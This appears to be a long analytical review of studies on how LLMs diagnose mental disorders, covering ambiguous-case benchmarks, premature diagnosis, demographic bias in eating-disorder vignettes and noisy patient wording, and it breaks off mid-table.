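DSM-5 separates schizoaffective disorder from major depression with psychotic features by timing. In depression with psychotic features, delusions and hallucinations occur only during depressive episodes. Schizoaffective disorder requires at least two weeks of delusions or hallucinations without a major mood episode, but mood episodes must be present for most of the illness's total duration.

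For example, a text might describe a bus driver who has been ill for fourteen months. For most of that time he has felt low, slept badly, lost weight, had no energy and thought himself worthless. He also hears a voice that insults him, and he believes that his neighbors are poisoning his water. The text doesn't state whether he ever heard the voice or held the belief when his mood was normal, so the case is ambiguous and the correct answer names both disorders.

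If an added sentence states that his mood was normal for four weeks in March and that the voice and the belief went away until he became depressed again, the diagnosis is major depression with psychotic features. If it states instead that the voice and the belief continued every day during those four weeks of normal mood, the diagnosis is schizoaffective disorder. A model has to name two diagnoses for the original text and one for each longer version.

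### Scores on the four types

Song and colleagues tested 22 models, the newest from late 2025. An answer had to match the correct set of diagnoses exactly, as with PsychiatryBench's subset accuracy. The table shows two proprietary models, GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and two open models that anyone can download, Alibaba's Qwen3 235B and Google's Gemma 3 27B.

| Model | Chart | Self-report | Ambiguous | Resolved | Overall |
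|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94.4% | 90.4% | 22.5% | 70.3% | 62.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.3% | 91.2% | 15.0% | 74.8% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 85.3% | 84.2% | 54.2% | 28.6% | 47.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92.9% | 84.1% | 52.5% | 9.2% | 36.9% |

All four models did well on the charts. MentaLLaMA, an open model trained further on social media text about mental health, did poorly, with its larger version getting 52% of the charts right and its smaller one 31%. Song and colleagues attribute this to the older model it was built on and the kind of text used to train it further.

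The overall score weights each type by its number of cases. For GPT-5.1:

$$\frac{1{,}725 \times 94.38 + 3{,}450 \times 90.43 + 6{,}525 \times 22.48 + 13{,}050 \times 70.30}{24{,}750} \approx 62.2$$

Resolved cases make up 53% of the total and account for 37 of the 62 points in GPT-5.1's overall score. There are so many because the researchers wrote two resolved versions of every ambiguous case, one for each diagnosis. This design is sensible, but it raises the overall scores of models that tend to name one diagnosis. If the four case types counted equally, GPT-5.1 would score 69.4%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 68.8%, Qwen3 235B 63.1% and Gemma 3 27B 59.7%. GPT-5.1 would move ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but its lead over Qwen3 235B would shrink from 15 points to 6. The ambiguous and resolved scores, read together, are a better measure of how a model handles uncertainty than the overall score.

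### Too many diagnoses, or too few

The open models tended to keep a diagnosis that the deciding fact had ruled out, while the proprietary models tended to commit to one diagnosis when two were still possible. Sensitivity and PPV show this more clearly than accuracy.

| Model | Ambiguous: sensitivity | Ambiguous: PPV | Resolved: sensitivity | Resolved: PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
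| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.51 |

On resolved cases, Gemma 3 27B included the correct diagnosis 96% of the time, but only half of the diagnoses it named were correct. A model that gave the right diagnosis plus one wrong one in every case would have almost the same figures. Claude Sonnet 4.5's results on ambiguous cases are close to those of a model that always names only one of the two correct diagnoses. Such a model would have a sensitivity of 0.50, a PPV of 1 and an accuracy of zero.

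The main weakness of exact-match scoring is that it treats an answer with only one of two correct diagnoses the same as an answer naming an unrelated disorder. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 15% on ambiguous cases, but its sensitivity and PPV together imply that it named at least one of the two correct diagnoses in more than nine cases out of ten. Whether a partly correct answer deserves credit depends on the two disorders. Omitting bipolar disorder for a depressed patient with some manic symptoms could lead to the wrong prescription, while confusing two neighboring depressive disorders may barely change treatment.

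GPT-4o, OpenAI's proprietary flagship model from 2024, falls between the open and proprietary groups, getting 40% of ambiguous cases and 48% of resolved ones right. OpenAI's later models were less accurate than its earlier ones on ambiguous cases but more accurate on resolved ones.

A low score on one type could simply reflect a habit of naming one diagnosis or two, so it helps to ask whether a model used the deciding fact at all. Suppose a model took no notice of it and answered ambiguous and resolved cases in the same way. If it named both diagnoses in a share $p$ of cases, it would be right on at most $p$ of the ambiguous ones. Of the resolved cases it could get at most $(1-p)/2$ right, because half of them resolve each way and its single answers would fit no better than chance. For such a model,

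$$\text{ambiguous score} + 2 \times \text{resolved score} \leq 100\%$$

GPT-5.1 reaches 163% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 165%, so the deciding fact clearly influenced their answers. Qwen3 235B is only just above the threshold, at 111%. Gemma 3 27B reaches 71%, which is compatible with not using the fact but doesn't prove it. By this measure, the proprietary models applied the rules much better, even though the open models were more than twice as accurate on ambiguous cases.

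### Telling the model how many diagnoses to name

For charts and self-reports, the prompt required the model to give the single most likely diagnosis. For ambiguous and resolved cases, the model had to work out how many diagnoses were correct and give one or more. The fall in scores from self-reports to resolved cases may therefore be due to harder cases, the freer choice of answers, or both.

Song and colleagues reran the resolved cases with two other prompts, one asking for all the diagnoses consistent with the patient's presentation and the other for the single best answer. Every model did well when asked for one answer and much worse with either the original prompt or the one asking for all consistent diagnoses. Models that had been keeping an excluded diagnosis could usually pick the right one when they had to choose.

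The researchers conclude that the models know the criteria but can't work out from the evidence how many diagnoses to give. The result is good evidence that the models know the criteria. But the single-answer prompt rules out over-diagnosis, so some improvement was certain. It also gives the models information that no clinician has, since the number of diagnoses is part of what a clinician wants to find out. The results with the open-ended prompts are closer to clinical practice.

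The MentalBench experiments did not repeat the prompt comparison on ambiguous cases, where the wording may matter more. The standard prompt asks whether one diagnosis or several are correct. For a patient with psychosis and low mood, the benchmark counts both schizophrenia and depression with psychotic features as correct, meaning that either might turn out to be true. But the two diagnoses compete to explain the same symptoms, so a reader could take the question to be about what the patient actually has and reasonably name the likelier one. The prompt about consistent diagnoses fits the benchmark's meaning better, and GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 might have named both more often in reply to it. None of the prompts let a model say that the text is inconclusive or ask for the missing fact.

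### Flaws in the published cases

Song and colleagues present three ambiguous cases as representative, and two of them look doubtful. In one, which pairs schizophrenia with PTSD, the patient believes that a colleague is in love with them and has a crawling sensation under the skin. The instructions for the case called for a traumatic event, but the text doesn't mention one. The benchmark still counts both diagnoses as correct, and a model that named only schizophrenia would be marked wrong.

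In the other, the patient's worries jump from the restaurant's deliveries to bills to ageing parents, and their muscles ache with tension. This is fairly typical of generalized anxiety. The text describes no compulsions and no single recurring thought, yet obsessive-compulsive disorder is one of the two diagnoses in the required answer.

The third example is convincing. A nurse has had two months of exhaustion and hopelessness, smells something rotting that nobody else can smell, and feels chosen to heal people. It's unclear from the text whether the strange experiences depend on the low mood. One of the resolved versions of this case has a different problem. Its answer is schizophrenia, although the illness began only two months earlier and DSM-5 requires signs of it for at least six months. The strict diagnosis would be schizophreniform disorder, which isn't among the 23 in the graph. Schizophrenia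 is still the best of the options, so this flaw probably had little effect on the models' scores.

Three examples are too few to estimate how many of the 6,525 ambiguous cases have similar faults. The two clinicians rated how well the text supported the diagnosis in a sample of 220 cases from all four types, and their average marks were 4.70 and 4.36 out of 5. Their marks for ambiguous cases were lower and more varied, ranging from 3 to 5, where 3 means that the text fits another disorder better. The researchers report no scores for clinicians answering the questions themselves. Without that check, the 15% and 22.5% probably overstate, by an unknown amount, how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 committed to a diagnosis too early.

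All the cases are also synthetic. LLMs wrote them from lists of symptoms and were told to include every one, so the patients are unusually cooperative and mention each symptom within 200 words. Real patients digress, contradict themselves and have more than one illness. The team acknowledges most of this and doesn't present the scores as evidence of reliability in a clinic.

### Where the errors cluster

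Errors on resolved cases were concentrated in two groups of disorders, with the disorders within each group sharing their main symptoms. Within the depressive group, models confused major depression with adjustment disorder (a reaction to a stressful event that doesn't meet the criteria for another disorder) and with bipolar disorder. They also often missed persistent depressive disorder, a depression that lasts at least two years but may involve fewer symptoms. Song and colleagues suggest that the models handle duration poorly and fall back on the more common diagnosis, but they did not test this, for example by varying only the duration.

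The benchmark's construction may be responsible for some of the confusion with adjustment disorder. According to the graph, low mood after a stressful event is major depression if the patient meets the full criteria for a depressive episode and adjustment disorder if not. But the researchers built the resolved cases on the same kind of shortened symptom list as the self-reports. Their printed example for major depression has four symptoms, but the criteria require five. A model that counts symptoms strictly therefore has some reason to choose adjustment disorder for such a text, even when the benchmark's answer is major depression.

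In the psychotic group, models confused schizophrenia, schizoaffective disorder and bipolar I disorder with psychotic features. To tell these apart, a reader has to work out which symptoms overlapped in time, as in the bus driver's case. Accuracy on self-reports also fell for most models on schizophrenia, delusional disorder, both forms of schizoaffective disorder and the hyperactive form of ADHD. Song and colleagues point out that earlier mental health datasets largely left out schizoaffective disorder, and suggest that this created a blind spot. It might have, but LLMs learn about disorders from far more than benchmark datasets, and the need to reconstruct a timeline would also explain these errors.

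Psychiatrists also find psychotic disorders difficult to diagnose. Presacan, Grama and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Before You Diagnose*, had two psychiatrists independently diagnose patients from 1,048 hospital notes. Of the notes that at least one of them labeled as moderate recurrent depression, both chose that label for 92%, compared with 69% for paranoid schizophrenia and 37% for unspecified acute and transient psychotic disorder. The models' trouble with psychosis may therefore come partly from the diagnostic categories. Agreement on depression was much higher than in the DSM-5 field trials, presumably because both psychiatrists read the same note, whereas the field-trial clinicians each interviewed the patient.

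Raballo, Ravenda and Mira (2025), in *Diagnosing schizophrenia spectrum disorders*, tested whether models recognize these disorders without a list of options. They used two vignettes of schizophrenia-spectrum illness, one obvious and one subtle, from an earlier study of leading international psychiatrists, only 33% of whom had diagnosed both correctly. Three proprietary models and three large open models diagnosed both correctly. The three small open models (Phi-3.5-mini, Ministral-8B and Llama-3.2-3B) recognized the obvious case but diagnosed the subtle one as some form of depression.

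Two vignettes are too few to support Raballo and colleagues' conclusion that the larger models reached the level of the best third of the psychiatrists. Both patients had the same kind of illness, so a model that diagnosed schizophrenia too readily would also have scored full marks. The vignettes were already freely available online and may have been in some models' training data. A tendency to overdiagnose schizophrenia can't explain the small models' error, but they made it with only one patient.

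### Did performance collapse on patients' own stories?

Model scores fell too little between charts and patients' own accounts to justify the word "collapsing", which Song and colleagues use in their conclusion. The ten models with fewer than 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size) lost 10.58 points on average, while the 12 larger models, which include all the proprietary ones, lost 3.74. GPT-5.1 fell by 4 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 3, and both stayed above 90%.

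The 3.74-point drop is an average across 12 models, two of which did better on self-reports than on charts. GPT-5-mini gained 17 points and GPT-4o gained 5. The other ten lost 6.8 points on average, and Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B lost the most, about 11 points each. It is unclear why GPT-5-mini got only 71% of the charts right, when charts should be the easiest cases.

The self-reports were also only partly incomplete. The researchers removed some symptoms but kept the essential ones, the duration and any special conditions, because they reasoned that a profile without them would no longer resemble the disorder. The self-reports therefore always included how long the patient had been ill, which real patients may leave out. The printed depression case recorded four symptoms out of five, so strictly the count would be undecided. But the prompt asked for the most likely of four diagnoses,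 and a model could score well by recognizing the general picture. The small drop shows that larger models can translate everyday speech into clinical terms, but it is weak evidence of whether they notice missing information.

### Premature diagnosis in newer models

No one seems to have published a rerun of the four types on models from 2026. Two later experiments do test whether 2026 models commit to a diagnosis too early, one with real hospital notes and the other with simulated interviews.

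Presacan and colleagues used notes from a psychiatric hospital in Romania, which they translated into English with an LLM. Each note has up to five parts, starting with the symptoms on admission, followed by history and examinations. The psychiatrists decided whether the whole note supported a diagnosis and, if it did, at which part the evidence became sufficient. They judged that about 9% of the notes did not support a diagnosis.

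When the researchers gave the models complete notes and told them to abstain if the evidence was insufficient, most still diagnosed more than 60% of the cases that the psychiatrists had judged undecidable. Gemma 3 27B diagnosed over 90% of them. Mistral 3.1 24B abstained more often, but also did so on nearly 60% of the notes that supported a diagnosis.

Gemma 3 27B's results fit poorly with the idea that open models are inclusive and proprietary ones decisive. It usually kept two diagnoses on MentalBench, but nearly always settled on one when it had to write its own answer from real notes. Its caution on the ambiguous cases would therefore have been a poor reason to choose it for such notes. The way a model errs seems to depend on the form of the question as well as on the model.

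In another set-up, the team revealed the notes one part at a time, with a prompt that asked for a diagnosis and mentioned that more information might follow. When the psychiatrists thought the first part was not enough, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 asked for more information in about a quarter of cases and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in more than half. The models answered early partly because the prompt asked for a diagnosis, but these early diagnoses were also less accurate than those made once the evidence was sufficient. An explicit instruction to ask for clarification or abstain reduced premature diagnoses but left more patients without any diagnosis, a trade-off similar to the one Watanabe's team found with clinical scoring systems.

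The notes come from one hospital, and the selection favored the longest ones, so ordinary notes would probably include more undecidable cases. The line between decidable and undecidable notes is also uncertain. The two psychiatrists disagreed about whether the information was sufficient in roughly 10% of the notes, about as many as they both judged insufficient, and a senior colleague settled those disagreements. The percentages for undecidable notes are therefore approximate, but a few disputed labels could not explain a rate above 60%.

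*DIPSY* (Shin, Kang and colleagues, 2026), published in November by much of the MentalBench team, turns the chart cases into interviews. An LLM plays the patient using the facts behind each chart, and reveals a symptom only when the interviewing model asks about it. After each reply, the interviewer lists the diagnoses it is still considering, and the researchers compare that list with the disorders that fit everything the patient has revealed so far. The table gives the results for 345 simulated patients, all played by GPT-5.6 Terra.

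| Interviewing model | Listed diagnoses that were still plausible | Plausible diagnoses that it listed | Average length (patient replies) | Final diagnosis correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72% | 59% | 8.4 | 76% |
| GPT-5.4 | 57% | 65% | 15.1 | 74% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 62% | 7.3 | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 52% | 46% | 11.5 | 46% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61% | 48% | 19.4 | 41% |

All the models except GPT-5.4 had a higher figure in the first percentage column than in the second, so they were dropping diagnoses that the patient's answers had not yet excluded. GPT-5.4 kept more possibilities open and needed nearly twice as many questions as Claude Sonnet 5 to reach about the same final accuracy. Dropping diagnoses early did not obviously hurt Claude Sonnet 5, but it might do more harm with real patients, since each simulated patient had exactly one disorder and met all its criteria.

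Qwen3 235B diagnosed 85% of the written charts correctly and 46% of the interviews, although the facts came from the same profiles. The gap doesn't isolate the effect of having to gather information, because the chart questions offered four options, while the interviews required the model to arrive at a diagnosis through its own questions. Qwen3 235B reached a wrong diagnosis with enough evidence to support it in 19% of interviews, and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 30%. These errors would all have passed a check on whether a model has collected the evidence for its own answer.

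## The same symptoms in a different patient: demographic details and eating disorders

The MentalBench team gave each set of symptoms to five invented patients who differed in age and occupation, assuming that these details should not change the diagnosis. McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a similar assumption in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*. They wrote descriptions of possible anorexia nervosa, an eating disorder in which people restrict their food until their weight is dangerously low but still fear gaining weight, and varied only the details about who the patient was.

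### Identical text under different headers

Every vignette began with a short header describing the patient, such as a low-income adolescent man who identifies as White, lives in an urban area and speaks limited English. The headers covered all 192 combinations of two genders, four racial or ethnic groups (White, Black, Asian and Latine, a gender-neutral form of Latino), three age groups, high or low income, fluent or limited English, and an urban or nonurban home. The researchers combined each header with clinical text in three writing styles and two versions, clear and ambiguous, for a total of 1,152 vignettes.

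In one of the clear cases, the patient has been cutting down on food for eight months, counts every calorie, has lost a clinically significant amount of weight and still fears gaining weight despite medical warnings. In the matching ambiguous case, the patient's appetite fell after a stressful event. The patient is withdrawn, shows little emotion, has lost some weight and denies being preoccupied with food or weight.

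The researchers gave all the vignettes to ten models, a cheaper and a more capable one from each of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral. They asked for only the most likely diagnosis and sorted the answers into anorexia, major depression, avoidant/restrictive food intake disorder (ARFID, in which people eat too little for reasons unrelated to weight or body shape) and "other".

Two vignettes that differ in only one detail of the header form a matched pair. If a model's answers differ systematically across many such pairs, that detail caused the difference. In hospital records, a gap in diagnosis between Black and White patients could have many causes, because the patients may also differ in income, access to care and how ill they are when they arrive.

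The remaining alternative explanation is chance. To check this, McCalla and colleagues ran 192 of the vignettes on eight of the models with the randomness control set to 0 and then to 0.1, and 97.5% of the diagnoses agreed. The models almost never varied on the clear cases, which made up half of these vignettes, so the disagreement on ambiguous cases could have been as high as 5%. That is still small compared with the gaps between demographic groups, some of which exceeded 35 percentage points.

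A matched pair doesn't show why the model responded to the header, because several causes would produce the same change in its answers. The training text may link a group with a diagnosis because clinicians diagnosed that group in a biased way, because writers repeated a stereotype, or because the disorder really is more common in the group. The people who rated the model's answers during training may also have preferred stereotypical ones.

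To find out why demographic details change a diagnosis, researchers have to look inside the model. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) uses activation patching, which replaces some of the numbers a model computes while reading a text. The researchers used it to make the model treat a patient as male or female when the text didn't state the gender. The position of the correct diagnosis in the model's list shifted much as it did when the text stated the gender. They tested only one general medical case for gender and one for race. Even a larger experiment of this type would show only how the model represents gender, not how it came to associate gender with a diagnosis.

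### Clear cases and ambiguous cases

The models diagnosed anorexia in nearly all the clear cases, whatever the header. They diagnosed it in 23.6% of the ambiguous cases on average, and agreement between the ten models was moderate (kappa 0.41). The table gives the results for the ambiguous cases, with odds ratios comparing each group with White patients, men or high-income patients.

| Patients | Diagnosed with anorexia | Odds ratio | Diagnosed with major depression | Odds ratio |
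|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 25.4% | – | 24.8% | – |
| Black | 15.6% | 0.51 | 62% | 6.09 |
| Latine | 7.4% | 0.20 | 71% | 9.57 |
| Asian | 46.4% | 2.88 | about 15% | 0.50 |
| Men | 29.8% | – | 49.1% | – |
| Women | 17.5% | 0.43 | 37.4% | 0.50 |
| High income | 27.2% | – | 40.4% | – |
| Low income | 20.1% | 0.61 | 46.1% | 1.41 |

The 15% figure for Asian patients can be calculated from the other rates because every group had the same number of vignettes. Limited English had a smaller effect than low income, in the same direction, and living in a nonurban area had no significant effect.

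Some of these details may be clinically relevant. For example, a clinician could reasonably consider whether a patient with little money has lost weight because they can't afford enough food. It's harder to think of a good clinical reason for the differences between racial groups.

### What an odds ratio of 6 means

McCalla and colleagues write that Black patients were "over 6 times more likely" than White patients to receive a diagnosis of major depression. The table shows 62% against 24.8%, which is 2.5 times as often. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and an odds ratio compares two odds. If 20% of one group receive a diagnosis, their odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying by 6.09 gives odds of 1.52, which correspond to a probability of 1.52/2.52, or about 60%. The diagnosis is then three times as common, not six. In general, for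 a baseline probability $p_0$ and an odds ratio OR,

$$p_1 = \frac{\text{OR} \times p_0}{1 - p_0 + \text{OR} \times p_0}$$

An odds ratio is close to the ratio of the two rates when an event is rare, but here they differ widely. If 24.8% of White patients receive a diagnosis, no group can receive it more than about four times as often, because four times that rate is already about 100%. The odds ratio of 9.57 for Latine patients therefore can't mean that they are nine times as likely to be diagnosed, and their observed rate is 2.9 times as high. Rates calculated from the odds ratios also don't match the observed rates exactly (6.09 applied to 24.8% gives 67%, not 62%), because the statistical model adjusts for the other details in the header and for differences between the ten LLMs.

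### Opposite effects for men and women

The odds ratio for Black patients pools men and women, whose results differed greatly. None of the 720 answers about White women gave a diagnosis of major depression, so White men must have received that diagnosis about half the time. The other figures in this table are estimates based on the published odds ratios and group averages.

| Patients | Women diagnosed with major depression | Men diagnosed with major depression |
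|---|---|---|
| White | 0% | 50% |
| Black | about 90% | about 35% |
| Latine | about 50% | about 95% |
| Asian | about 15% | about 15% |

Compared with White patients of the same gender, Black women received the diagnosis far more often and Black men received it less often (odds ratio 0.48). The pooled odds ratio of 6.09 averages these opposite effects, so it doesn't describe either group. McCalla and colleagues report that race and gender interact, and warn that some of the interaction estimates are unstable because of the zero. They call the pooled odds ratios stable, which is fair in terms of statistical precision, but a clinic that relied on them would wrongly expect Black men to receive the diagnosis more often than White men.

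Surprisingly, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B diagnosed major depression in none of each model's 72 White women, though they did so in 54% and 62% of all ambiguous cases, respectively. The printed examples of ambiguous wording also differ. In the full example, the patient denies being preoccupied with food or weight, which points toward depression. Phrases quoted elsewhere describe a patient who seems "preoccupied with monitoring intake" and worries about gaining weight, which points toward anorexia.

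If some demographic groups had received one wording more often than others, the header alone would not explain the differences. McCalla and colleagues state that the clinical text was character-for-character identical within each matched pair, and nothing they report directly contradicts this. They published all 1,152 vignettes, so anyone can check how the wordings were distributed. Until someone does, it seems wise to treat the size of the effects as less certain than the narrow confidence intervals suggest.

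### Comparison with clinicians' biases

The models' lower rates of anorexia for Black, Latine and low-income patients may not be errors, but they run in the same direction as known biases among clinicians. In a 2006 experiment by Gordon and colleagues, cited by the health organization Black Health, clinicians read identical case descriptions and identified a Black woman's eating as a problem 17% of the time and a White woman's 44% of the time. Psychotherapy Bulletin's *Identifying Eating Disorders in Latinas* cites further evidence that clinicians recognize eating disorders less often in minority women, even when symptoms are equally severe. In *A qualitative study of perceived social barriers to care for eating disorders*, an African American patient recalled that her psychologist hadn't believed she had an eating disorder because she did not fit the stereotype.

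The models named anorexia nearly twice as often for Asian patients as for White ones. By contrast, *Who gets treated for an eating disorder?* cites a large survey of American and Canadian students in which Asian students had symptoms of eating disorders more often than White students but were less often diagnosed. McCalla and colleagues suggest that the training text may associate Asian people with thinness, but they didn't test this.

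The shift toward depression for Black patients is also hard to attribute to clinicians' diagnostic habits. McCalla and colleagues cite evidence that clinicians tend to miss depression in Black patients and diagnose schizophrenia instead. In emergency records analyzed in *Bias Detection in Emergency Psychiatry*, Black patients made up 41.2% of those with schizophrenia and 28.7% of other psychiatric patients. That gap does not prove bias by itself. The eating disorder vignettes contained no psychotic symptoms, so they couldn't show whether the models share clinicians' tendency to diagnose schizophrenia in Black patients.

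*Exploring Biases of Large Language Models in the Field of Mental Health* (Schnepper, Roemmel and colleagues, 2025) found that, overall, the models named anorexia more often for men than for women. Both the stereotype and the real frequencies would predict the opposite. According to the paper, the stereotypical patient with anorexia is a thin, affluent White girl, and men are only about 10 to 25% of people with anorexia or bulimia. The gap was reversed only among Latine patients, with 7 anorexia diagnoses in 720 answers about men and 99 in 720 about women.

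McCalla and colleagues suggest that training meant to reduce gender stereotypes may have overcorrected. Another possibility is that many women received a different eating disorder diagnosis. The study counted ARFID as a separate category, and its "other" category included atypical anorexia, in which a person has the other features of anorexia without the low weight. These two categories made up about 45% of the answers about women, compared with 21% for men, although "other" also included adjustment disorder. The low rate of anorexia diagnoses in women goes against the stereotype, but it doesn't show that the models overlooked eating disorders in women.

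### What the ambiguous cases measure

McCalla and colleagues describe the ambiguous cases as mainly consistent with anorexia and warn that the models could send patients to the wrong care. But in the printed example, major depression, ARFID or a request for more information would all be defensible replies. The DSM criteria for anorexia require both a fear of gaining weight, or behavior that prevents weight gain, and a disturbed view of one's own body or of the danger of being underweight. The patient in the example denies the preoccupation and has an unremarkable body image assessment.

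The experiment therefore measured how much the diagnosis depends on the patient's identity, not how often it was wrong. This dependence is a serious problem in itself, since one patient might go to an eating disorder service while another with the same symptoms might get an antidepressant. The estimates by race and gender also imply that changing only "White" to "Black" changed the diagnosis in at least half of the matched pairs, averaged over men and women.

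The set-up probably made the differences larger than they would be in ordinary use, because the models could give only one diagnosis and the temperature, which controls randomness, was set to 0.1. For example, a model might choose anorexia 55% of the time and depression 45% at a temperature of 1. At 0.1, each probability is raised to the tenth power and rescaled, so the model chooses anorexia 88% of the time. If the header reverses the original balance to 45% and 55%, anorexia falls to 12%. A ten-point shift at a temperature of 1 therefore becomes a 76-point shift at 0.1. This example is simplified because it treats each diagnosis as a single choice, but it shows how a low temperature can magnify a small bias while reducing run-to-run variation.

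The instruction also gave three diagnoses as examples of the answer format, including major depression and anorexia. These two were the most common answers, and the examples may have encouraged the models to choose them. McCalla and colleagues acknowledge that a prompt asking for several possible diagnoses might reduce the effect, but they did not try one.

### Differences between the ten models

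The table gives each model's rates on the ambiguous cases.

| Developer | Cheaper model | Anorexia | Depression | More capable model | Anorexia | Depression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 25.2% | 54.3% | GPT-4o | 17.6% | 40.8% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku | 45.6% | 28.5% | Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.9% | 42.0% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek Chat | 32.3% | 36.3% | DeepSeek Reasoner | 17.7% | 45.9% |
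| Meta | Llama 3.1 8B | 25.2% | 62.2% | Llama 3.3 70B | 13.3% | 24.6% |
| Mistral | Mistral 7B | 27.3% | 58.2% | Mistral Large | 17.6% | 44.3% |

In every family, the more capable model diagnosed anorexia less often, which is reasonable if most of the ambiguous texts resembled the printed example. All ten models, including the more capable ones, diagnosed depression more often in Black patients than in White patients, with odds ratios from 2.69 for Llama 3.1 8B to 11.72 for Mistral Large. The effect of gender was less consistent. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B diagnosed anorexia more often in women, while most of the others did so more often in men.

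Models from the same developer did not necessarily agree. Kappa was 0.01 between the two Mistral models but 0.84 between GPT-4o and DeepSeek Reasoner. If a hospital replaced one model with a newer one from the same company, the diagnosis could therefore change in many of its ambiguous cases.

The researchers ran eight of the models in October 2025 and the two Claude models in February 2026. They chose models that the public and low-budget clinics commonly used, not the most advanced ones. They left out GPT-5, which was already available, because they had built their software for the previous generation, and left out Google's Gemini because of access problems. The results are therefore evidence about older models, and nobody seems to have rerun the vignettes on the leading models of late 2026.

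### Smaller effects in other experiments

In *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) reviewed 24 studies published up to July 2024, 22 of which found demographic bias. They caution that studies that find no bias are less likely to be published. The psychiatric experiments below used more typical cases than McCalla's team did and mostly found smaller or less consistent effects on diagnosis.

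*Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment* (2025) tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and a medical version of Llama on ten cases. The text either left out race, implied it or stated that the patient was African American. Two psychologists compared the answers and found little bias in the diagnoses, but the models often proposed worse treatment when the text indicated race. According to *Schizophrenia Diagnoses By Large Language Models Show Highest Likelihood Of Racial Bias*, the raters used a scale from 0 to 3, and most diagnostic scores were 1.5 or lower. Since 1.5 is halfway up the scale, "little" may understate the bias. With ten cases and a subjective rating, the experiment could also easily have missed a moderate effect.

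In *Implicit Gender, Racial, and Ethnic Biases in Large Language Models*, Pendse, Jain and colleagues (2025) changed the names, pronouns and descriptions in 97 DSM-5 training cases to suggest 39 demographic groups. GPT-4o, the most accurate of the six models they tested, named at least one correct diagnosis in 82.8% of cases. Its accuracy did not differ significantly by race or ethnicity, but it was higher for women and lower for nonbinary patients. GPT-4o also added diagnoses outside the reference standard in 70.3% of cases, and some of its diagnoses, such as antisocial behavior, appeared only for patients of color. Checking accuracy alone would have missed this, because a model can name the correct disorder for everyone and still add different wrong ones for each group.

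Schnepper and colleagues took 30 published cases of anorexia and bulimia, changed the gender of the patient and the patient's partner, and asked ChatGPT-4 to fill in questionnaires on the patient's behalf. Scores for eating disorder symptoms were almost identical for men and women (5.65 and 5.61). Both were close to the scale's maximum of 6, which left little room for a difference, and the researchers had added the diagnosis to the text in about half of the cases. Men received lower scores for mental quality of life (12.8 against 15.1), but the evidence for this gap was weak (P = .04). The symptom scores and McCalla's clear cases both suggest that a patient's gender matters little once the text establishes the eating disorder.

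How the text conveys identity can also change the result. Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis*, gave GPT-4o sentences describing symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and asked it to match each one with a gender or with the word "basketball", a control. When the options were "women" and "men", it linked inattentive symptoms with women in 80.4% of its gendered answers. When the options were first names, the figure was 38.5%. But "women" always came before "men" in the first version, and the male name came first in the second, so a preference for the first option could explain the reversal. The task also didn't ask for a diagnosis, so the study mainly shows that a test using one way of indicating gender, in one order, can't establish which way a model is biased.

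Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, controlled more carefully for such problems, though they studied pain treatment, not psychiatry. They stated race and sex in some versions and used only names in others, with at least two names per group in their own cases. They also compared each patient with a White man using the same random seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices, and measured how often answers changed when the text stayed the same. In their larger experiment, with 17 models that included Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, none of 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Their smaller experiment could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in decisions about opioids. The choice of model mattered much more. The same White male patient received the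 high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings.

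## Typos, slang and tone: noisy wording

In the eating disorder experiments, only a short header changed, and the clinical text beneath it was always tidy prose. But people describing their own symptoms misspell words, go off topic, exaggerate and hedge. Researchers reproduce this noise in a controlled way to test whether it changes a model's diagnosis.

### How researchers make a text noisy

The easiest way to add typos to a text is with a short program that deletes, swaps or replaces letters at random, at a set rate. A similar program can insert a sentence of filler. Slang and tone are hard to produce by rule, so researchers usually ask an LLM to rewrite the text. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) told a small Llama model to make patients' messages "uncertain" by adding hedges such as "kind of" and "maybe", or "colorful" by adding exclamations, mild expletives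 and words such as "really" and "very".

Here is an invented complaint of depression with five noisy versions.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Clean | For the past three weeks I have felt low nearly every day. I sleep badly, I have no appetite, I am always tired and I cannot concentrate at work. I have never had a period of unusually high mood or energy. |
| Letter errors | For the past three weeks I have felt low neraly every day. I sleep badly, I have no appetit, I am always tird and I cannot concentrate at work. I have never had a peroid of unusually high mood or energy. |
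| Filler | For the past three weeks I have felt low nearly every day. My sister has moved to the coast and keeps sending me photos of her dog. I sleep badly, I have no appetite, I am always tired and I cannot concentrate at work. I have never had a period of unusually high mood or energy. |
| Slang | For three weeks now I've been really down pretty much every day. My sleep's a mess, I'm right off my food, I'm knackered all the time and I can't focus at work. I've never had a spell of being weirdly hyper or buzzing. |
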